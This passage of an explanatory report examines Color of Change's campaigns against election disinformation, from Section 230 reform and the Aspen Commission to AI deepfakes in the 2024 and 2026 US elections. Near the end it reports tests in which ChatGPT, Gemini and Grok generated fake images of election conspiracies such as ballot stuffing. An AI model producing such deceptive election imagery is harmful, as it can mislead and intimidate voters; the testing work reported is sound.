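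The second proposal would have removed immunity for a platform's own product design, including the software that recommends groups, accounts and videos. It could have covered a suggestion that a follower of Black Matters also follow Blacktivist. It is less clear whether it would have covered the interest categories behind the advertisement, although the co-chairs argued that microtargeting can be used to violate civil rights law. A plaintiff would again have needed a valid claim. The more certain benefit is that more evidence of what platforms did would have become public, because courts often dismiss Section 230 cases before a platform has to disclose any documents.

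### How close was this to what Color of Change wanted?

The advertising archive would have extended the group's 2017 demand for the Russian advertisements into a permanent rule for all advertisements. The superspreader proposal was also in line with the group's objection to Facebook's exemptions for politicians. But the Commission did not adopt Robinson's 2019 call for a ban on all misinformation in political advertisements.

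Two weeks after the launch, Robinson asked a House subcommittee for two measures the Commission had not recommended. In *Testimony of Rashad Robinson, President of Color Of Change* (2021), he called for independent audits of technology products before their release, comparing them to drug approvals, and for antitrust action against the largest companies. He also supported three bills to amend Section 230. The subcommittee was considering a fourth, the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, according to the Benton Institute's *Holding Big Tech Accountable*. The Commission had cited that bill as an example of its product design proposal.

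Robinson's testimony conflicts on one point with the report he had just co-written. The Commission recommended that platforms teach users to judge information and give them better tools for doing so. Robinson told Congress that "consumers' literacy or use of technology is not the problem" and that solutions that shift the burden to consumers are fake. He probably accepted the recommendation as part of a compromise, but he has a point about voter suppression. A reader in 2016 could check every fact in a Blacktivist post and still not discover that a Russian company had written it.

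Other civil rights groups were more careful about Section 230. The Leadership Conference's *Statement to House Energy and Commerce Committee on Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021), written for the same hearing, urged caution in case changes to the law did "more harm than good". The coalition had worked with Color of Change on the Facebook audit.

### The criticisms

The law professor Jonathan Turley (2021), in *Fighting "Information Disorder"*, called the report an endorsement of censorship. He objected that it left "misinformation" and "disinformation" poorly defined, gave government a role in fighting them and proposed penalties for people who spread them. He also described Robinson as one of the most outspoken advocates of censorship, citing Robinson's boycott threats against companies such as Facebook.

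Turley overstates the case, because the report defines both terms and asks platforms, not the government, to penalise superspreaders. The co-chairs wrote that their federal strategy was not a call for new powers, and Krebs said at the launch that it should not become a "Ministry of Truth", according to Route Fifty's *Information Disorder Is Biggest Social Danger, Commission Warns*.

Still, the definitions are broad. They cover "misleading" information as well as false information, and people often disagree about what is misleading. The superspreader proposal also covers accounts that avoid direct claims by "just asking questions", which could include honest sceptics. In their interim report, the Aspen Institute's *Commission on Information Disorder*, the co-chairs had announced that they would not recognise criticism from people who present false information as a difference of opinion. This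 did not make their judgement easier to trust, since someone would first have to decide which critics those were.

Liability raises another free speech problem. *What can we do about society's 'information disorder'?* (2021), a Columbia Journalism Review article, noted that Daphne Keller, a Stanford specialist in internet law, had raised concerns about conflicts between regulating algorithms and the First Amendment. A company that can be sued for recommending a post has a reason to stop recommending anything controversial, including lawful posts by Black activists. This worry is more plausible given Robinson's own testimony to Congress that Facebook's research had found its automated moderation more likely to disable the accounts of Black Instagram users, often for talking about racism.

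The co-chairs wrote that commissioners had concluded new constraints on harmful speech would probably censor some valuable speech by accident, including advocacy for minority groups. Robinson sounded less worried at the launch, where he called free speech "a straw man in some ways" and said there had always been rules to protect the public from harm. That is true of fraud and defamation, but it does not answer the objection about lawful speech.

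The journalist Joseph Bernstein questioned whether false information does as much harm as the Commission assumed. In an essay for the September 2021 issue of Harper's, he called the Commission the latest addition to "Big Disinfo", a field he compared to an environmental agency for content. In the passage that beSpacific reposted, he argued that this field assumes bad information changes beliefs or behaviour much as smoking causes cancer. According to Lawfare's *The Disinformation Industrial Complex*, he thinks the issue attracts far more attention and money than it merits.

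The Commission's line about disinformation being a symptom is a quotation from Mike Masnick's Techdirt essay *Most Information About Disinformation Is Misinformation*, which praises Bernstein and argues that people exaggerate the power of online falsehoods. Masnick reproduces Bernstein's account of two studies. One found that more than 90 per cent of the Facebook users it examined had never shared an article from a fake news site. The other estimated that if a fake article were as persuasive as a television campaign advertisement, the articles in its database would have changed vote shares in 2016 by hundredths of a percentage point.

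The co-chairs' best reply is that platforms withhold the data researchers would need to measure the harm. This is a strong argument for the transparency proposals, which would be worth having even if the harm turned out to be small, but a weaker one for changing liability law before the data are available. The studies Bernstein cites also provide little evidence about boycott appeals, because they are about false news and vote choice, not turnout.

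The Commission also proposed studying ways to compensate people harmed by false information, though CJR noted that it was unclear how this would work. Uncertainty about effects is a particular problem here, because a voter would presumably have to show that a specific message had kept them from voting, and even the turnout records in the Wisconsin study cannot establish that for an individual.

### What happened afterwards

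The Commission had no power to carry out its proposals. Aspen Digital's *Commission on Information Disorder Final Report* (2021) describes its immediate follow-up, a competition that offered up to five teams $5,000 each to develop prototypes and one of them $75,000 to put its idea into practice. Krebs thought the transparency recommendations, at least, were achievable, because both parties were worried about social media.

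The platforms later moved in the opposite direction. Meta had provided CrowdTangle voluntarily, so when it closed the tool, voting rights groups had no legal right to a replacement of the kind the Commission wanted. Meta also ended its US fact-checking programme, which had been one of its ways of identifying accounts that repeatedly shared false claims.

The idea of regulating product design returned to Congress in 2026 in bills to protect children. In late June, the House passed a package of online safety measures by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package left out a "duty of care", a legal obligation to guard against harm, which senators considered essential. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described a competing Senate measure as an obstacle to the House package becoming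 law. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals covering addictive design features and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and several senators called the House package "toothless". These bills reflect the same view as the Commission's, that a platform's design can cause harm, but they are meant to protect children, not voters.

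## What did Color of Change ask of AI companies, and were its fears borne out?

In 2024 Color of Change turned from the platforms that spread election material to the companies whose generative AI can make it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The group's petition, *Tell AI Companies*, was mostly about deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

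Color of Change made five demands of AI companies. It wanted them to direct people to verifiable sources of election information and to ban the use of their tools to make election deepfakes. It also wanted them to keep improving their filters for election falsehoods while making disinformation campaigns harder to produce, and to help social media platforms enforce stricter rules, including better labels. Finally, it wanted them to work openly with civil rights groups to understand threats to Black communities, much as it had wanted Facebook to do.

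Color of Change justified these demands by comparing the threat to 2016. It wrote that AI was making "this kind of voter suppression a reality once again", in a more sophisticated form. It also told its members that "concerted efforts to keep Black voters out" had made the 2016 result possible. The turnout studies do not establish that online messages decided the election, though "concerted efforts" could also include voter identification laws and other offline suppression.

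The comparison is also weak because the IRA did not need realistic fakes to pose as Black activists. Software that invents people and writes in their voices is closer to what the IRA did than a forged video is. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a recent case in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, until OpenAI detected and stopped them. A ban on deepfakes would not have covered those articles, but the demand for limits on disinformation campaigns would.

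A separate petition urged Google, Meta and other large platforms to "stop amplifying election lies". Common Dreams reported that Color of Change accused them of cutting moderation staff and removing election protections, a fair description of what several had done since 2022. The group also published a wider policy programme that year, the Black Tech Agenda. Color of Change (2025) later described it as a vision of technology that serves rather than exploits Black communities.

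### Two fakes from 2024

In March 2024 the BBC reported that supporters of Donald Trump were sharing AI-generated pictures of him with Black people who did not exist. Mark Kaye, a Florida radio host, had made one of Trump embracing a group of smiling Black women. Another showed Trump on a porch with young Black men, with a caption claiming that he had stopped his motorcade to meet them. It had more than 1.4 million views on X, where users added a note identifying it as AI-generated.

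Kaye told the BBC that he was a storyteller, not a photojournalist, and did not claim the picture was accurate. If one photo on Facebook changed somebody's vote, he said, the problem was with that person. His defence does not excuse the porch picture, because its caption presented an invented event as news, though he may be right that one photo changes few votes.

Cliff Albright, co-founder of the campaign group Black Voters Matter, saw the pictures as part of a more organised effort. He told the BBC that there had been documented attempts to target disinformation at Black communities again, especially younger voters, and that the pictures served a "very strategic narrative" about Black support for Trump. Color of Change responded to the report by warning of "targeted intimidation of Black voters" and calling for a ban on AI in political advertisements.

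These pictures were disinformation, and the porch picture was a fairly clear case, but they were not intimidation or voter suppression. They contained no threat and did not tell anyone to stay home. They were apparently meant to win Black votes for Trump, and Common Dreams paraphrased Albright as saying the same.

The other well-known fake of that year was used for voter suppression. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* recounts that in January, up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire received an automated call in which a copy of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The call told Democrats to save their votes for November, falsely implying that they could not vote in both the primary and the general election. This was similar to the false claims about primaries that Facebook had banned in 2018.

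A street magician in New Orleans made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls, responded in February by banning cloned voices in automated calls. It later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. He also faced 13 felony charges, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

If both fakes count as suppression, the word covers any lie that reaches Black voters, including one meant to persuade them to vote. Distinguishing suppression from persuasion also affects the remedy, because a fake picture of a candidate's supporters is much closer to ordinary campaign exaggeration and so harder for a regulator to punish. The New Hampshire call also does not fit the petition's account of who is at risk, since the state is one of the whitest in the country.

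### Should AI be banned from election material?

A ban on AI in political advertisements would have missed both cases, because the pictures were ordinary social media posts and the Biden message was a phone call. It would also have stopped some honest campaigning, such as a candidate using AI to translate an advertisement into a language they do not speak.

Satire is a harder problem. *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 case about a man who lied about winning a military medal, established that the First Amendment protects many false statements. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) argues from that ruling that false political speech, including deepfakes, has strong protection. The paper also examines state laws' exemptions for parody and satire and the rules on disclaimers.

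California tried a broad ban. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* reports that a federal judge put one of the state's laws on hold over First Amendment concerns. The man who challenged it had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. The judge struck the law down in August 2025.

Color of Change addressed its petition to companies, which the First Amendment does not restrict, so they can refuse to make any picture. But a company would still have to separate satire from deception, usually without knowing what the user will do with the picture. Someone could have posted the porch picture as a joke, but the caption about the motorcade turned it into a false report.

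A narrower rule, against AI-generated content that falsely depicts candidates in political advertisements, is easier to defend. Four senators, two from each party, introduced a bill to ban such content in September 2023. The public appears to agree with the principle. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a survey in which 95 per cent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Still, The Express Tribune (2026) reported in March 2026 that there was essentially no federal regulation.

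Almost all the state laws that R Street Institute reviewed protected candidates and campaigns but did not address deception about the election process, which matters more for voter suppression. A fake video of an election official announcing that a polling place had closed might not break such a law. California's law did cover the election process, but it also restricted deepfakes of candidates, and a court struck it down on free speech grounds. A law limited to false statements about when, where and how to vote would probably have a better chance in court and would address Color of Change's main concern more directly.

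### What happened in 2024

The predicted surge in AI deception did not happen that year. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases from elections around the world, taken from a database kept by the magazine WIRED. They judged that 39 were not meant to deceive. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

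They estimated that producing each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, for example, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as a slowed-down recording of Harris, outnumbered AI-generated fakes in the US election by seven to one. Their explanation is that AI makes false material cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute to voters.

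This is good evidence that deepfakes did not transform the 2024 election, but weaker evidence about targeted suppression. The database holds only cases that somebody noticed, and journalists are most likely to miss messages shown to a small group. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many entries may be missing. They also put wrong answers from chatbots in the non-deceptive half, which is correct as a matter of intent, but a voter who gets the wrong date from a chatbot can still miss the election.

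They also argue that misinformation changes few minds because it mostly reaches people who already agree with it. This is a strong argument about which candidate people support, but a weaker one about turnout, because someone who already half believes that voting is pointless can decide to stay home without changing sides.

They doubt that many people who got the New Hampshire call would believe the president was phoning them personally. This slightly underrates the call, since campaigns often send recorded messages from politicians. But there is no good estimate of how many people the call kept from voting, and nobody repeated it on a large scale. An expert interviewed by PolitiFact saw no large campaign late in the 2024 race that misled voters about polling places and affected turnout. Tech Policy Press cites Alan Turing Institute research that found no significant evidence that AI had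 altered election results.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more in 2026 than in 2024. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Sponsors had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with the less than $50,000 the project found for 2024. A count published after the election put spending at $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the advertisements.

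The project explains its method in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its staff followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and looked for AI visuals in the material they were already tracking. They consider the result an undercount, because AI is often hard to detect and no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose its use.

The dollar figures are estimates of what sponsors spent on whole advertisements, not just on the AI in them. An advertisement counts in full whether it uses a computer-generated handshake in place of stock footage or an invented speech. The rise from almost nothing to $187 million is therefore a good measure of how quickly campaigns adopted the technology, but not of how much they lied with it.

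Some of them were certainly deceptive. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that he never gave. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes another ad that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Both ads attacked a candidate without telling people not to vote.

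Disclosure laws did little to warn viewers. Thirty states required some kind of disclaimer, but Greenwood reports that only 27 per cent of the 220 advertisements had one. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state legislation. Texas bans political deepfakes, but only in the last 30 days before an election, according to PolitiFact. A group called Citizens for Sanity had posted six AI-generated advertisements mocking Talarico months before that window. The Express Tribune cites research suggesting that labels do not stop false advertisements from persuading people, so the stronger labelling the petition demanded may not help much.

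Talarico won even though he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, according to Javaid (2026) in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) similarly found that AI ads did not seem to sway the elections as a whole. Talarico's victory is weak evidence on its own, because he might have won by more without the advertisements, but a large effect on vote choice now looks unlikely.

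Evidence about the effect on turnout is missing. Neither the Wesleyan count nor the review of 78 cases was designed to measure whether Black voters saw more AI-made material than others, or whether it kept any of them from voting. Such evidence can take years to appear, as it did for 2016, when Kim and colleagues published their estimate almost ten years after the vote. Two weeks after the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open.

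AI could plausibly keep people from the polls by frightening them with fake images, a risk that has little to do with attack advertisements. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* describes fabricated pictures that spread in the confusion after two killings, before verified information was available. A fake photograph of armed men outside a polling station could spread the same way on election morning, and this would be voter intimidation. The scenario is still hypothetical, and the Wesleyan figures are not evidence for or against it.

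### What the AI companies did

By March 2024, OpenAI had said it would not let people use its tools to create content for political campaigns and would watermark pictures from its image generator. Meta had barred political campaigns from using its generative AI tools, and Google had required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads. Late in the 2024 campaign, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering questions about the election.

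These rules were aimed mainly at campaigns and advertisers, so they were less useful against a supporter like Kaye. Watermarks also often disappear as a picture moves from one platform to another, according to Biometric Update, which cites the US standards agency. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology urged social media platforms to renew the commitments they had made for 2024.

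In tests in 2026, the companies did best on the petition's demand for reliable election information. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, put 400 questions to each of six models, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. For each state tested, it asked 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote and five built around disputed claims. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that the models rarely affirmed the false claims. For ordinary questions they relied heavily on government sources, which is more or less what Color of Change had asked for.

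The States United Democracy Center, which tested the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI search, was less satisfied. CyberScoop reported in August that AI companies had reduced errors on basic election information but still fell short in important ways. Small error rates matter more than in 2024 because an AI summary is now often the first thing people see when they search. In a survey cited by Xinhua, about two in five voters had already received election details that way, although only 1 per cent considered AI their most credible source.

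The companies did much worse on images. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not refuse requests for pictures based on familiar conspiracy theories, such as election workers stuffing ballot boxes. The same study, which ran from February to August, found that chatbots consistently argued against such theories in writing. Ahmed, who worked on the study, adds that most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. Follow-up tests in October still found significant flaws.

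Three of the best-known AI companies had not met the petition's demand to block election deepfakes, regardless of their current written policies. In hindsight, this is the petition's strongest demand. The failure is real even though nobody has shown that it changed turnout, and refusing to produce a fake photograph of ballot fraud would restrict very little legitimate speech.

### New leadership and a wider agenda

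Robinson had left by the time the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Portia Allen-Kyle, the interim executive director, responded for the group, and her response is its latest documented position on AI. Color of Change joined more than 80 organisations in demanding a "People's AI Action Plan". Their joint statement mentioned misinformation in the media among several harms, but Allen-Kyle focused on wrongful arrests after facial recognition, automated lending decisions and polluting data centres. She asked Congress for mandatory bias audits, community consent for technology infrastructure and real penalties for discriminatory AI.

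Nadine Smith, who had led the LGBTQ rights group Equality Florida since its founding, became president on 12 January 2026. The announcement (Color of Change, 2025) listed work on redistricting under voter protection, including support for a successful ballot measure in California. Smith also wanted to counter the concentration of media ownership, and said the group could become a "trusted media platform" for its 7 million members. If it did, members could check rumours about their polling places with a group they already know.
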